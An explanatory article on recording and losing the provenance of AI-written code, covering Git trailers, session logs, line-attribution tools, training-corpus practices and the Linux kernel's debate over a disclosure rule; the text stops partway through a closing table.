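# Marking machine-written code, and what unmarked code does to later training

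## How machine-written code gets into repositories and training sets

Machine-written code is code that a language model produced, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. Much of it now comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. Developers keep this code in repositories, which hold a project's files and their history, and companies and research groups copy public repositories to train later code models. A piece of code's provenance is which person or model wrote it, with what tool, and who approved it. Software projects have long recorded some of this information, mainly to credit contributors and trace bugs. They did not design these records to distinguish human from machine authors, and the information that would do so can be lost at several points between an agent's first draft and a later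 model's training data.

### One change, from agent to corpus

Suppose a function in an open-source project crashes whenever it receives an empty list. A user reports the crash in an issue on the project's tracker, and a developer gives the issue to a coding agent. The agent finds the function, rewrites eight lines, adds a test and runs it. The code's origin is clearest at this point, because the tool's log holds the request and the edits, and the developer knows which lines came from the model.

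The developer then saves the change as a commit in Git, the version-control program that most projects use. Each commit has a checksum that identifies it, an author's name and email address, a date, a message describing the change, and a separate field for the committer. The author is "the person who originally wrote the work", and the committer is whoever last applied it, so a contributor who sends in a patch and the core member who applies it both get credit. A model has no obvious place in either field. Git takes both names from the developer's settings by default, so a commit that an agent wrote in full carries the developer's name unless a person or tool sets a different one.

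Some coding tools leave signs of their use in commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for such signs. The agent OpenHands commits under its own account. Replit writes "Generated by Replit" in the message, and Aider adds "(aider)" to the developer's author name. Many Claude Code commits end with a trailer, a structured line at the foot of the message, that names Claude as co-author. Cursor left almost nothing in the commits of the December 2024 snapshot, although its settings files appeared in 28,909 projects.

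Next the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the project. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment, approve, or request changes, and can discuss particular lines. The record of these decisions and comments shows who approved the change, but not how closely they read it. An approval means only that the change is ready to merge.

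In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 9,799 pull requests submitted by agents. Of those that were merged, 15.4% needed explicit help from a reviewer, who gave feedback or added commits, and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. A merged pull request from an agent can therefore contain code written by a person, and the merge does not prove that a person read the agent's code.

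Merging can make it even harder to tell who wrote what. Suppose the developer's branch has four commits: three by the agent, each with a trailer, and one in which the developer renamed a variable. An ordinary merge keeps all four. A squash merge combines them into one, and GitHub's *Pull request merges* warns that the intermediate commits are not kept as separate commits on the base branch. GitHub drafts the combined commit's message from the pull request's title, description or commit information, depending on the project's settings, and the person merging can edit it. The trailer may be lost at this step, or it may remain and apply to the developer's change as well as the agent's.

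Someone then copies the repository into a training set. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, is a large open dataset for training code models, and its construction is public. The crawler visited 224 million GitHub repositories, finishing on August 7, 2025, and downloaded a single snapshot of each one's default branch, the main line of the project, without its Git history. The filtered training version holds about 4.9 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Each file comes with its path, language, licence and modification time, and each repository comes with facts such as its star count. The dataset has no fields for author, commit message or review, so it doesn't record that an agent wrote the eight lines.

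Hugging Face keeps the identifier of the commit from which it took each snapshot, so a user could look up the history on GitHub if the repository is still there. The cleaning steps do not reliably separate agent-written code from human-written code. One filter drops files with an auto-generation marker in their first five lines, which catches the output of conventional tools such as parser generators but keeps a function that an agent wrote in an ordinary source file. Another groups near-identical files and keeps one from each group, choosing by stars, then forks, then licence, then the age of the repository. If an agent has written the same helper file for a thousand projects, this filter removes most of the copies, but it would also remove most copies of a file that a thousand people had pasted from a textbook.

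A later model trained on the corpus becomes slightly more likely to write functions like the agent's. Its output enters new repositories, and the process repeats.

### What each kind of training takes from the record

Pretraining on files is the broadest use of a repository. The model learns to predict each next token of source text, so the builder needs little more than the files. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes the usual preparation as identifying languages, screening licences and metadata, and removing generated or sensitive content and near-duplicates. Builders also add code that they deliberately generated with a model. The corpus in *daVinci-LLM* (2026) combines GitHub repositories that had at least 10 stars with a public collection split into "synthetic" and "non-synthetic" parts, the latter about 220 billion tokens. "Non-synthetic" here means that the code came from GitHub, so a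 function written by an agent counts as non-synthetic once it is committed there.

A model can also learn from code changes. The training data then includes the code before an edit, the reason for the edit and the edit itself, sometimes with reviewers' comments. Developers use such data in fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model, or in "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and the final tuning. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced 16.4 million pull requests to 2 million. They kept merged or approved changes, attached the text of linked issues, and checked that each converted edit reproduced the final file exactly. After training on this data and a further round of tuning, their model's success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a test built from real issues, was 13.6 percentage points higher than the standard instruction-tuned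 model's.

Their data preparation discards pull requests from automated accounts, which it identifies by usernames that begin or end with "bot" or match services such as dependabot, a program that updates a project's dependencies. About a quarter of the raw collection matched. This filter would miss an agent working under a person's account.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) follows a similar plan with about 10 million merged pull requests, again leaving out those that bots created, and adds developers' comments and reviews for part of the collection. It also uses a language model to rewrite the commit messages, because many are just a word like "fix". This gives the new model a clearer explanation of each edit, but the explanation is machine-written even when a human developer made the commit, and any trailer in the original message may be lost.

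In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is trained towards the attempts that score well. For code, the score often comes from tests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned GitHub pull requests from 2021 to 2025 into 807,693 such tasks. The problem statement is the linked issue or, if there is none, the pull request's description. The merged patch is the reference solution, and a script checks the model's attempt. The script must fail on the code before the patch and succeed after it. The agent that builds the task can use the project's own tests or write new ones, so a machine may have written the tests too. *SWE-Universe* calls the patch an "expert reference solution", but it selected pull requests by size, tests and linked issues, which don't show whether a person wrote the patch.

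When the reward comes from tests, who wrote the reference patch matters only indirectly, because any solution that passes earns the reward. It matters more directly when the reward depends on similarity to that patch. *SWE-RL* (2025) scores an attempt from 0 to 1 by its textual similarity to the patch in the repository. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also uses similarity, and calls the reference a "human-written golden patch". If an agent wrote the reference patch, training rewards the new model for writing code similar to the agent's.

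Users' approval can also serve as the training reward, before any code is merged. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code-editor company Cursor turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the retrained model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Because this training uses the company's own logs, the model's contribution is known, and an edit can influence the model before it is committed. Updates this frequent are unusual. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), coding agents still learn from user feedback mostly offline, with old interaction logs used in a later round of training.

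### Four ways of knowing that a machine wrote something

Someone who meets the eight lines later, in the repository or in a corpus, has four kinds of evidence to look for.

| Evidence | Example | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Declared record | A trailer that names the model | A person or tool that writes it truthfully at the time, and a history that keeps it |
| Watermark | A statistical pattern in the generated code | A model operator who inserts it, a key or rule for finding it, and edits light enough to leave it intact |
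| Trace left by the tool | A bot account, a settings file | Current knowledge of each tool's habits, and access to the place where the trace lies |
| Classifier's guess | A score based on the style of the code | Labelled examples that resemble the code in question, and an error rate low enough for the use |

A co-author line that a tool adds by default, and that the developer never notices, is partly a declaration and partly a trace. Traces also miss many machine-written commits. In a snapshot from October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 Claude Code commits by searching for the tool's own account, and 850,157 once they also searched for signatures in commit messages. The larger figure is still a lower bound, because neither search can find a commit without a mark.

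When code is copied into a corpus as bare files, its commit trailers and account names are lost. A settings file such as CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude, may still be there, but it shows only that somebody set the project up for the tool, not which lines the tool wrote. Watermarks and classifiers work on the text itself. Whoever runs the model has to plan for a watermark in advance. Classifiers appeal to researchers who study old code because they need no such preparation, but they will label some human-written code as machine-written.

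### Degrees of authorship, and two questions that authorship does not settle

The eight lines were an easy case, because the agent wrote all of them. Often a developer types the start of a line and accepts the model's ending, or the model drafts forty lines and the developer rewrites ten, moves a check and deletes the comments. In the most automated cases, an unattended agent takes an issue, produces a pull request and answers the reviewer, and a person only merges the result. No natural threshold separates these cases. Models also edit code that people wrote. *Droid*, a dataset of code sorted by origin, has one class for human-written code that a model modified or extended, and another for generated code meant to pass as human-written.

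Whether code counts as machine-written also depends on the unit being labeled. A person may have written nine-tenths of a file while a model wrote all of its newest function, and a commit that changes both people's code and the model's is neither wholly human nor wholly machine-written. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which ran a detector over the history of the 1,000 top GitHub repositories, labels commits, files and functions separately. Any count of machine-written code, and any rule that requires people to disclose it, has to specify the unit and how much of it a model must have written. Two counts made in good faith can differ widely because they use different definitions.

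Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code is not enough to judge its quality. An agent may, for example, correctly fix a human-written function that crashed. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on quality problems in code models, therefore advises projects to put generated changes through the same build and release checks as human ones, though these checks don't identify who wrote the code.

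A developer who submits an agent's patch can take responsibility for it without having written any of it, just as a core member has always been able to take responsibility for a stranger's patch. In the example, the agent is the author, the tests provide evidence of quality, and the developer who submitted the change and the reviewer who approved it could be held responsible if it fails. A single "AI-generated" label indicates only roughly who wrote the code, and doesn't indicate its quality or who is responsible for it.

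### Why the missing information might matter

Unmarked machine-written code may harm later models. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) describe a loop in which each model learns the errors and limited variety of the last, a form of model collapse. They repeatedly fine-tuned code models on generated code, and every version of the procedure left the models worse than they began. Public repositories, however, mix new machine output with a large stock of older human work, and much of the new code has passed a compiler, a test or a reviewer, so the size of the harm in practice is an open question. Outsiders can rarely settle it by inspecting the training data, since many model developers do not disclose their corpora in full. Open data does not always help either. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that none of the released vulnerability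 datasets it examined carried usable authorship information for individual samples.

The other concern is that code can enter a project under a developer's name without anyone being ready to answer for it. This would remain a concern even if no model ever trained on public code again. For example, an agent may write a change, a second model may review it, and a developer may merge it under their own name. A user who later finds a security hole may be unable to learn who, if anyone, understood the code. *AI Code in the Wild* reports that where review is shallow, defects introduced by AI persist longer and spread to more files and repositories. This is consistent with the concern, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shallow review, because the paper relies on a detector to label authorship and projects that review carelessly may be careless in other ways.

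## Recording machine authorship in the commit

A developer who wants later readers to know that a model wrote some code usually records this in the commit, because the commit is stored with the code. The record can be a line in the commit message, a link to a log of the agent's session, or a list of the lines the agent wrote. Readers can learn more from the more detailed records, but those records depend on more software working correctly each time someone edits, moves or merges the code.

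### Trailer syntax

A Git trailer such as "Assisted-by: Claude" consists of a key, a colon and a value, a format Git's manual compares to email headers. The key cannot contain spaces, so hyphens join its words. A long value can continue on the next line if that line starts with a space. Trailers must come at the end of the commit message, after a blank line, and only the patch can follow them when someone sends the change by email.

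A commit message for the empty-list fix might look like this:

```
Handle an empty list in total_price()

The function read the first item before checking that there was one.
Return zero for an empty list, and add a test for that case.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-5
Signed-off-by: Dana Reed <dana@example.com>
```

The Assisted-by line gives the tool and the model. Dana Reed uses the Signed-off-by line to certify the right to submit the change. Neither line shows how much of the change the model wrote.

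Small mistakes in layout can hide a trailer from software, though a person reading the message would notice nothing wrong. If Reed adds a closing remark in a new paragraph below the trailers, Git treats that remark as the end of the message and finds no trailers. If Reed puts the remark directly under the sign-off, with no blank line, Git still finds both trailers. It accepts a group that includes ordinary text as long as at least a quarter of the lines are trailers and one of them is a type that Git itself generates, such as Signed-off-by, or that the user has configured. Without the sign-off, the same remark would make Git miss the Assisted-by line, unless someone had configured that key.

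The command `git interpret-trailers` can add a trailer in the right place, and its `--parse` option prints the trailers that Git recognises. A project that relies on trailers can check each new commit with this option.

### Co-authored-by, Assisted-by and Generated-by

Git does not prescribe what a trailer means, so projects and toolmakers have adopted different keys for AI.

| Trailer | Plain meaning | Who reads it | Weakness |
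|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authored-by | The person or tool named helped to write the change | Hosting sites and project tools that already support co-authors | Also names people, and suggests that a model can be an author |
| Assisted-by | The tool named helped, and a person remains the author | Reviewers and maintainers in projects that have adopted it | Covers anything from one suggestion to the whole change |
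| Generated-by | The tool named produced the change | People who search a project's history for machine output | Overstates the tool's part if a person rewrote much of the code |

GitHub originated the Co-authored-by convention, and many project-management tools support it, according to *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial Apache Software Foundation draft for contributors to its projects. A toolmaker can therefore write "Co-authored-by: Claude" with an Anthropic email address and expect it to work with existing software.

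Some developers object to the word "author". The Apache draft cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US appeals court held in March 2025 that only natural persons can be authors under copyright law. The draft nevertheless accepts a co-author line for Claude as a record of provenance that makes no legal claim. But its best practices advise contributors to keep Co-authored-by for people and to consider a new key, ai-assisted-by, for tools. The draft leaves the choice to each project.

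Others object because a commit also shows who is responsible for the code. PHP Boy Scout's blog post *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026) supports crediting AI in documentation and specifications but not in commits, arguing that the name on a commit is like a signature. This keeps responsibility clear, but later readers can't tell which changes the model helped with.

Under the Linux kernel's documentation, an Assisted-by trailer names the tool and a separate Signed-off-by trailer names the person who is legally accountable. *[PATCH] Documentation*, Blake Morrison's proposal to add a further trailer, reproduces the kernel's example: "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Coccinelle and sparse are code-analysis programs. Contributors do not list basic tools such as compilers and editors.

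For someone who only wants to find machine-written code, using a consistent name for the tool matters more than the choice of trailer key. A search for Co-authored-by lines would return many human collaborators, while a search for Claude's email address would return only commits that credit Claude. Assisted-by avoids the argument over authorship, and it seems the better choice for a project that can pick its own key and configure its tools to read it.

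### Links to the agent's session

According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, Copilot is the author of each commit the agent makes, and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. This reverses the usual arrangement, so a program that always treats the co-author as the machine would mistake the person for the machine in these commits.

In March 2026 GitHub added another trailer to these commits, Agent-Logs-Url, which links to the session's log. A reviewer who wonders why Copilot changed a condition can follow the link and read what the agent was doing, and an auditor can do the same long after the merge.

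The link to the session log, which GitHub calls permanent, is useful only while the log exists and the reader has permission to open it. Toolmakers have reasons to restrict access, since logs can contain private material. Git AI, a tool for recording which lines an agent wrote, moved its session transcripts out of repositories in version 1.0, partly to keep personal data and secrets from leaking into Git. On its platform for companies, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript, according to Git AI's *Changelog*. If that person leaves, an investigator may have the link but be unable to read the transcript.

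### Records of individual lines

Git AI began as one developer's attempt to find out how much of their code was machine-written, and is now part of OpenAI. The dashboards in Cursor and Claude Code counted the lines the tools inserted, but the developer found that these totals never came close to the number of added lines GitHub reported for the same period. An agent may write a function three times before anyone commits it, so counting insertions overstates what reaches the repository.

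Git AI instead compares files before and after each edit by an agent. Just before the agent changes a file, the tool saves a checkpoint and attributes any changes since the previous checkpoint to a person. Just after the edit, it saves another and attributes the new changes to the agent. When the developer commits, the tool combines the checkpoints into a list of line ranges, each with the session that produced it. It stores this list as a Git note, which is text that Git attaches to a commit without altering the commit or its message.

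The method depends on agents reporting their own edits. Git AI does not try to recognise machine-written code by its style, and its documentation calls such detection an "anti-pattern". This avoids a classifier's false alarms, but the tool records code from any source that doesn't report to it as human-written. If a developer pastes in a function from a chatbot's web page, the next checkpoint will attribute the function to the developer.

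Agents can also write code indirectly, for example by running a command that generates a database file. Git AI now attributes such files to the session that ran the command. *Agent Trace* (2026), Cursor's draft specification for exchanging line records between tools, recommends the same treatment.

An Agent Trace record lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the line ranges that each conversation produced. It can name the model and link to the conversation. Each range can be labeled human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both machine output that a person edited and human code that a model edited. The specification does not cover legal ownership or code quality.

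The January 2026 draft, version 0.1.0, still has gaps. Its line numbers refer to the file at a particular commit, but the field that identifies the commit is optional, and the shortest valid example omits it. A reader of such a record would know that an agent wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, but not which version of the file. The formal schema also requires a version number with two parts, such as 1.0, so a strict checker would reject the specification's own examples, which use 0.1.0. The draft leaves each toolmaker to decide how to store the records.

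### Following lines as the code changes

Suppose an agent wrote lines 10 to 25 of a file, and someone later adds five lines at the top. The agent's code is now on lines 15 to 30, but the record still gives the old numbers. Both Git AI and Agent Trace handle this with `git blame`, a command that finds the commit that last changed each line. The procedure for one line has three steps:

1. Run `git blame` to find the commit that last changed the line, and the line's number in that commit.
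2. Find the authorship record for that commit and file.
3. Check whether the old line number falls in a range that belongs to an agent.

This works as long as the commit keeps its identifier. A rebase, which replays a branch's commits on top of a newer version of the project, gives every replayed commit a new identifier. Squashing or amending also produces a commit with a new identifier. `git blame` then points to a commit with no record, unless a tool has moved the record to it.

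After a rebase, Git AI goes through the new commits in order, compares their changes with the old branch, and writes new notes for the lines it can match. After a squash, it merges the notes from all the original commits. According to its documentation, this usually takes 5 to 100 milliseconds after the Git operation finishes. The documentation lists renaming a file with `git mv` and two less common commands as known gaps.

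An Agent Trace record can include a hash, a short code that a program computes from the text of a line range. If someone moves the range to another file unchanged, the hash still matches. But the hash covers the entire range, so changing one character in a 16-line block breaks the match for all 16 lines. The specification leaves the handling of rebases and merges to toolmakers and includes a request for feedback.

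Git AI's changelog records repeated failures in tracking authorship. Several teams lost notes or got wrong ones after squash merges, pull requests from forks, and rebases. Later, after some teams lost records under heavy load, the developers rewrote the whole system for carrying authorship through these operations and added automated tests that try random sequences of them. In repositories that receive about 1,000 commits an hour, so many people were updating the shared notes at once that some updates never arrived. Git AI now offers a separate server for such repositories.

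Updates to the agents have caused other failures. Copilot's command-line tool, OpenAI's Codex Desktop and Cursor each renamed or added editing functions, and Git AI silently stopped recognising those edits. Because Git AI attributes unexplained changes to people, such a failure would make a team's share of human-written code appear to rise. Its changelog also describes the opposite error, where notes for commits made only by people picked up leftover traces of an AI session. A team that uses these figures should make test commits of known origin after every agent update.

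### One squash merge, three kinds of record

Suppose a branch changes 300 lines, of which an agent writes 180 and a developer writes 120. The developer then rewrites 60 of the agent's lines, replacing each with one new line, and squash-merges the branch. In the merged code, 120 lines are as the agent wrote them, 60 are the developer's replacements for the agent's lines, and 120 were the developer's from the start.

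| Record | What a reader can learn after the merge | What the reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer | A model contributed to the 300-line commit | Which lines the model wrote, or how many |
| Session link | What the developer asked for, and the 180 lines that the agent first wrote | Who rewrote 60 of those lines, if it happened outside the session |
| Git AI's line record | 120 lines come from the agent, and 180 count as human | From the line ranges alone, that 60 of the human lines replaced the agent's |
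| Agent Trace, using its "mixed" label | 120 lines are AI, 60 are mixed and 120 are human | How much of each mixed line comes from the agent |

The first two rows assume that the trailer and the link survive the squash, which isn't guaranteed. Someone counting machine-written lines from trailers would get either 300 or zero, although 120 of the agent's lines remain.

A reader with access to the session could compare the log with the merged code and find the 120 unchanged lines. The comparison would not prove that a person wrote the rest, since the developer might have used a second tool.

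The line record gives the best count, but that count depends on how the tool treats edited lines. Git AI attributes a line to a person who changes it between two agent runs, so the 60 lines would count as the developer's even if the developer had only renamed a variable. If the developer had made the same change while resolving a conflict during a rebase, Git AI would have tried to match the lines to the agent. An agent may also be recorded as the author of a person's function after only reindenting it.

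Summary figures can hide these choices. A sample report in Git AI's introductory documentation describes a commit with 104 added lines, 28 human and 76 AI, and lists 47 AI lines as "accepted". The commit is 73% machine-written if all the AI lines count, but 45% if only the accepted ones do.

A program on the developer's computer can't detect a squash that GitHub runs on its own servers, so a team that merges through the website needs an automated step there to transfer the Git notes. An ordinary copy of a repository also leaves out the notes unless the person copying it asks for them.

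### When a tool's default is wrong

Most developers will not write a trailer by hand every time, so coding tools often add one automatically. This makes disclosure more common, but an error in the default can affect many commits. In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, credited its Copilot assistant for work that people had done themselves. False credits are hard to remove because correcting a commit message creates a new commit with a new identifier, which causes trouble for everyone who has already copied the old one.

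A toolmaker can reduce the risk by adding the trailer only when the commit contains a line the model edited, not whenever the assistant is switched on. The editor should also show the full message, including the trailer, before the developer commits. Project maintainers can test a new editor version by committing a small handwritten change and checking that no AI credit appears.

Claude Code adds a trailer to commits by default. In March 2026, leaked source code showed that the tool also had an internal mode that removed attribution from public commits by employees of Anthropic, its maker. Anyone searching for the trailer would miss these commits and might take them for unaided human work. A missing trailer is therefore only weak evidence that nobody used Claude Code, though finding one is good evidence that someone did.

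### When developers disclose, and how others respond

In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) examined 14,300 commits from 7,393 GitHub repositories, made from January 2023 to December 2025. A program sorted the commit messages by wording. It found explicit credit, such as "generated by Copilot", in 29.5% of them and a vaguer acknowledgement, such as "ChatGPT helped", in 1.0%. Another 64.8% only mentioned an AI tool, and the remaining 4.8% did not mention one.

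Kraishan's interpretation of this as a paradox, in which developers widely use AI but avoid saying clearly that it wrote their code, is stronger than the data support. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so the 95.2% that mention AI reflect the search and do not measure how many developers use it. The "only mentioned" group includes messages such as "Adding Copilot support", where developers may have been connecting their software to Copilot without using it to write anything, in which case they had nothing to disclose.

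Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% credited it explicitly, compared with 12.2% for ChatGPT, 9.0% for Copilot and 8.6% for Cursor. Kraishan suggests that Anthropic's emphasis on transparency has shaped the habits of Claude's users. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code automatically adds a trailer to commits, which discloses its use even if the developer does nothing.

Explicit credit was close to zero in early 2024. It rose from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September, then settled at around 40% in October and November. A jump this large in two months also looks more like the spread of a tool that adds its own credit than a change in social norms, though norms can change quickly.

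To study how others respond, Kraishan compared 311 pull requests that explicitly credited AI with 2,897 that only mentioned it. The explicit group averaged more comments per pull request (3.68 against 3.05), and more of its comments contained a question (38.4% against 31.2%). Both differences are small compared with the ordinary variation between pull requests. The number of formal reviews did not differ significantly. The tone of the comments, which a program scored by counting positive and negative words, was close to neutral in both groups.

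This is mildly reassuring for a developer who fears a hostile reaction, but it doesn't test the effect of disclosing AI use instead of hiding it. The comparison group includes many changes to AI-related software, and developers who concealed their use can't be identified within it. Differences between tools were also much larger than those between kinds of disclosure. More than half the comments on Cursor-related pull requests contained questions, compared with about a fifth for Claude.

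The sample may also differ from the one Kraishan meant to collect. The stated rules required repositories with at least 100 stars that were created before 2023, but 92.8% of the commits came from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, and most came from repositories created in 2023 or later. The results therefore describe small, recent projects better than large, established ones, whose maintainers might be most concerned about disclosure.

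### Forged marks and signatures

Trailers are ordinary text, so anyone who can write a commit message can credit a model that took no part, remove the name of one that did, or add another person's sign-off. The author and committer fields offer little more protection. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) explains that the contributor's software supplies both fields, so anyone who can write to a repository can enter any name and email address. An attacker who takes over a minor account could make a commit look like the work of a trusted maintainer.

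In October 2026 GitHub began recording which user account pushed (uploaded) each commit. A project can now block a commit if the committer's email address does not belong to that user. These changes make it harder to impersonate another developer, but they don't show whether a model wrote the code, since an agent may work through a developer's account.

A cryptographic signature can provide stronger evidence of identity. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the exact content, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the content and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the content is true, so a developer can sign a commit that falsely claims to be entirely handmade. A toolmaker's signature on each edit would be better evidence that the tool produced it, but people could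 still remove the signature or use a tool that doesn't sign.

Signatures also have to survive routine operations such as a rebase. In *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, Morrison proposed a system meant to achieve this. Separate trailers record the person who acted (Acted-By), any automated bot (Executed-By) and any AI tool (Drafted-With). Three optional trailers hold the signature and information about the key. The signature covers the commit's tree hash, a checksum of all the project's files at that point. Morrison expected the tree hash to stay the same in a rebase, whereas a commit identifier also depends on the message, the dates and the previous commit, all of which may change.

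In April 2026 Morrison asked the Linux kernel developers to mention Acted-By in their documentation for coding assistants. The patch proposed only an optional, unsigned line with a stable name for the contributor, and referred to the larger system as one way to use it. Morrison argued that email addresses change when people switch employers, and that some contributors use pseudonyms.

The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked who wanted the trailer and why anyone would use two names. Morrison conceded that the commit proposing it did not need one. Another developer, Vlastimil Babka, pointed out that the kernel no longer required a legal name in Signed-off-by, which removed one of Morrison's reasons for a separate field.

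Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation rejected the patch and raised a more serious technical problem. Kernel contributors email their patches, and a maintainer applies them with `git am` to a copy of the project that has usually changed since the contributor wrote them. Even if the patch itself is identical, other files differ, so the tree hash differs and the signature fails. Ryabitsev also expected maintainers to refuse patches containing long strings that only special software could interpret, as they had refused an earlier trailer called Change-ID.

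Morrison agreed that most signatures would fail in the kernel's process, withdrew the patch and said the scheme would go to Git's own mailing list first. A maintainer could avoid the mismatch by signing the final version after applying a change. That signature would confirm what the maintainer accepted, but the maintainer would still have to rely on the contributor to say which tool had written the change.

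## Requiring disclosure: project rules and legal duties

Trailers, session links and line records help later readers only when contributors supply them, so some projects require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Others ban machine-written code or have no rule. The Linux kernel's developers made a trailer mandatory in February 2026, but their senior maintainers agreed to drop it eight months later. Laws in the European Union and China require AI companies to mark what their systems generate, though neither law mentions source code.

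### Four rules to choose from

| Rule | What contributors must do | Who can use the information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Submit no machine-written code, or none above a set size | Nobody, because honest contributors have nothing to disclose | Maintainers can rarely prove that someone broke it |
| Mandatory trailer | Add a line to the commit message | Reviewers, and anyone who later searches the history | Contributors forget or avoid it, and the line is permanent |
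| Disclosure at submission only | Describe the AI's part in the pull request or covering email | Reviewers, and anyone who looks up the old discussion | Copies of the repository usually lack it |
| No rule | Nothing | Nobody, unless a contributor volunteers it | Reviewers have to ask or guess |

The best choice depends on who needs the information and for how long. A reviewer deciding how closely to read a patch needs it for a few days. Someone looking for all the code a particular model wrote may need it years later, and also needs the model's name. A rule only adds work if nobody in the project will use the information for either purpose.

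Any disclosure rule also needs a threshold. When kernel developers debated removing their trailer requirement in July 2026, one participant asked how much help from a model should trigger it. The participant's list of cases began with a patch that a model wrote from a single prompt, followed by one that a model wrote and a person then reviewed carefully. The kernel's documentation set no lower limit for language models, so a contributor who used a chatbot only to translate the commit message could have read the rule as requiring the trailer or as not requiring it.

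Bans on AI-generated code need a threshold too. The GCC compiler project refuses only significant AI-generated changes, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026). System76, which makes Linux computers, went further in October 2026 and banned AI-generated content from its COSMIC desktop, according to a ZDNet passage quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026).

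A ban can suit a project that has few reviewers or wants to avoid legal doubt, because a maintainer can reject an openly machine-written patch without reading it. But a ban gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI, and the project then learns less than it would from a disclosure rule. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted machine-written contributions, but gives no count.

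### How the kernel adopted its trailer

Kernel contributors usually start an emailed series of patches with a cover letter, a message that explains the whole series. When a maintainer applies the patches, each patch's commit message enters the Git history, but the cover letter normally stays in the mailing list's archive.

The patch *Tool disclosure tag* (July 2025) started a discussion about where to disclose AI use. Konstantin Ryabitsev argued for the cover letter and gave a sample disclosure for a patch series that a model had partly generated and a developer had then heavily modified, which is more than a trailer can easily convey. Ryabitsev was also open to a standard line at the foot of the letter, so that people could search the archives for it.

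There was little pressure to decide. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for the Linux development news site LWN, said in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025) that the kernel had not yet received a flood of "vibe-coded" patches. People generate such patches from prompts and do little to inspect the result.

Kernel developers discussed the question in December 2025 at the Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting of about 30 developers. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) introduced its report of the discussion as "Toward a policy for machine-learning tools in kernel development". Later that month Sasha Levin of Nvidia posted a patch with guidance for AI tools and their users, based on the summit's consensus. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, merged the guidance on 10 February 2026, according to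 the file's history log.

Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, in the version for Linux 7.0, gave contributors this format:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The stated purpose was to "track the evolving role of AI in the development process". The same document barred AI agents from signing off on patches and made the human submitter responsible for reviewing the code.

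Torvalds had never expected the guidance to stop bad patches. In January, before merging it, he argued that people who send low-quality AI output do not label it (Linux Stans, *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, 2026).

The introduction of the rule also went badly. On 10 March, Van Assche (2026) pointed out that checkpatch, the kernel's script for finding mistakes in patches, gave a warning about the new trailer. On 30 March, Corbet (2026) noted that the main guide to submitting patches did not mention the requirement, and proposed a short paragraph to fix this. For at least the first seven weeks, then, a contributor could follow the main guide and never learn of the rule.

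Even the finished texts differed on how strict the rule was. According to the guidance for AI tools, contributors "should" include the trailer, but the new paragraph in the main guide used "need to" and added that leaving it out might impede acceptance of their work.

### July 2026: shorten it, enforce it or drop it

On 1 July the kernel developer Christian Brauner questioned why the project needed to know which model a contributor had used. Brauner complained that the Git history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies, and proposed replacing the model names with "LLM" (large language model).

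Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for the names. Developers could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, or if a model turned out to favour a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet could not guess whether either use would matter in practice.

Corbet also counted 706 commits with the trailer, about 5% of the total, in 7.2-rc1, the first test release of Linux 7.2. Corbet thought the project should either enforce the rule or drop it, because "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful."

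The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping it. Layton argued that many people did not comply, that the trailer advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman answered the first point with "Then let's move to get people to follow it". Stoakes (2026) quotes the exchange in a reply.

Others wanted to keep the trailer but change its contents. Theodore Ts'o objected to requiring a model's name because some developers work with unreleased products whose names may be secret, as quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026). Ts'o added that the tool, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, could matter as much as the model inside it. Laurent Pinchart preferred to record what the contributor had used the model for, in a proposal quoted by Stoakes. Ryabitsev had already taught an agent to add similar notes. The main proposals looked like this:

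| Example | What it would record |
|---|---|
| `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse` | The agent, the model and the code checkers (the existing rule) |
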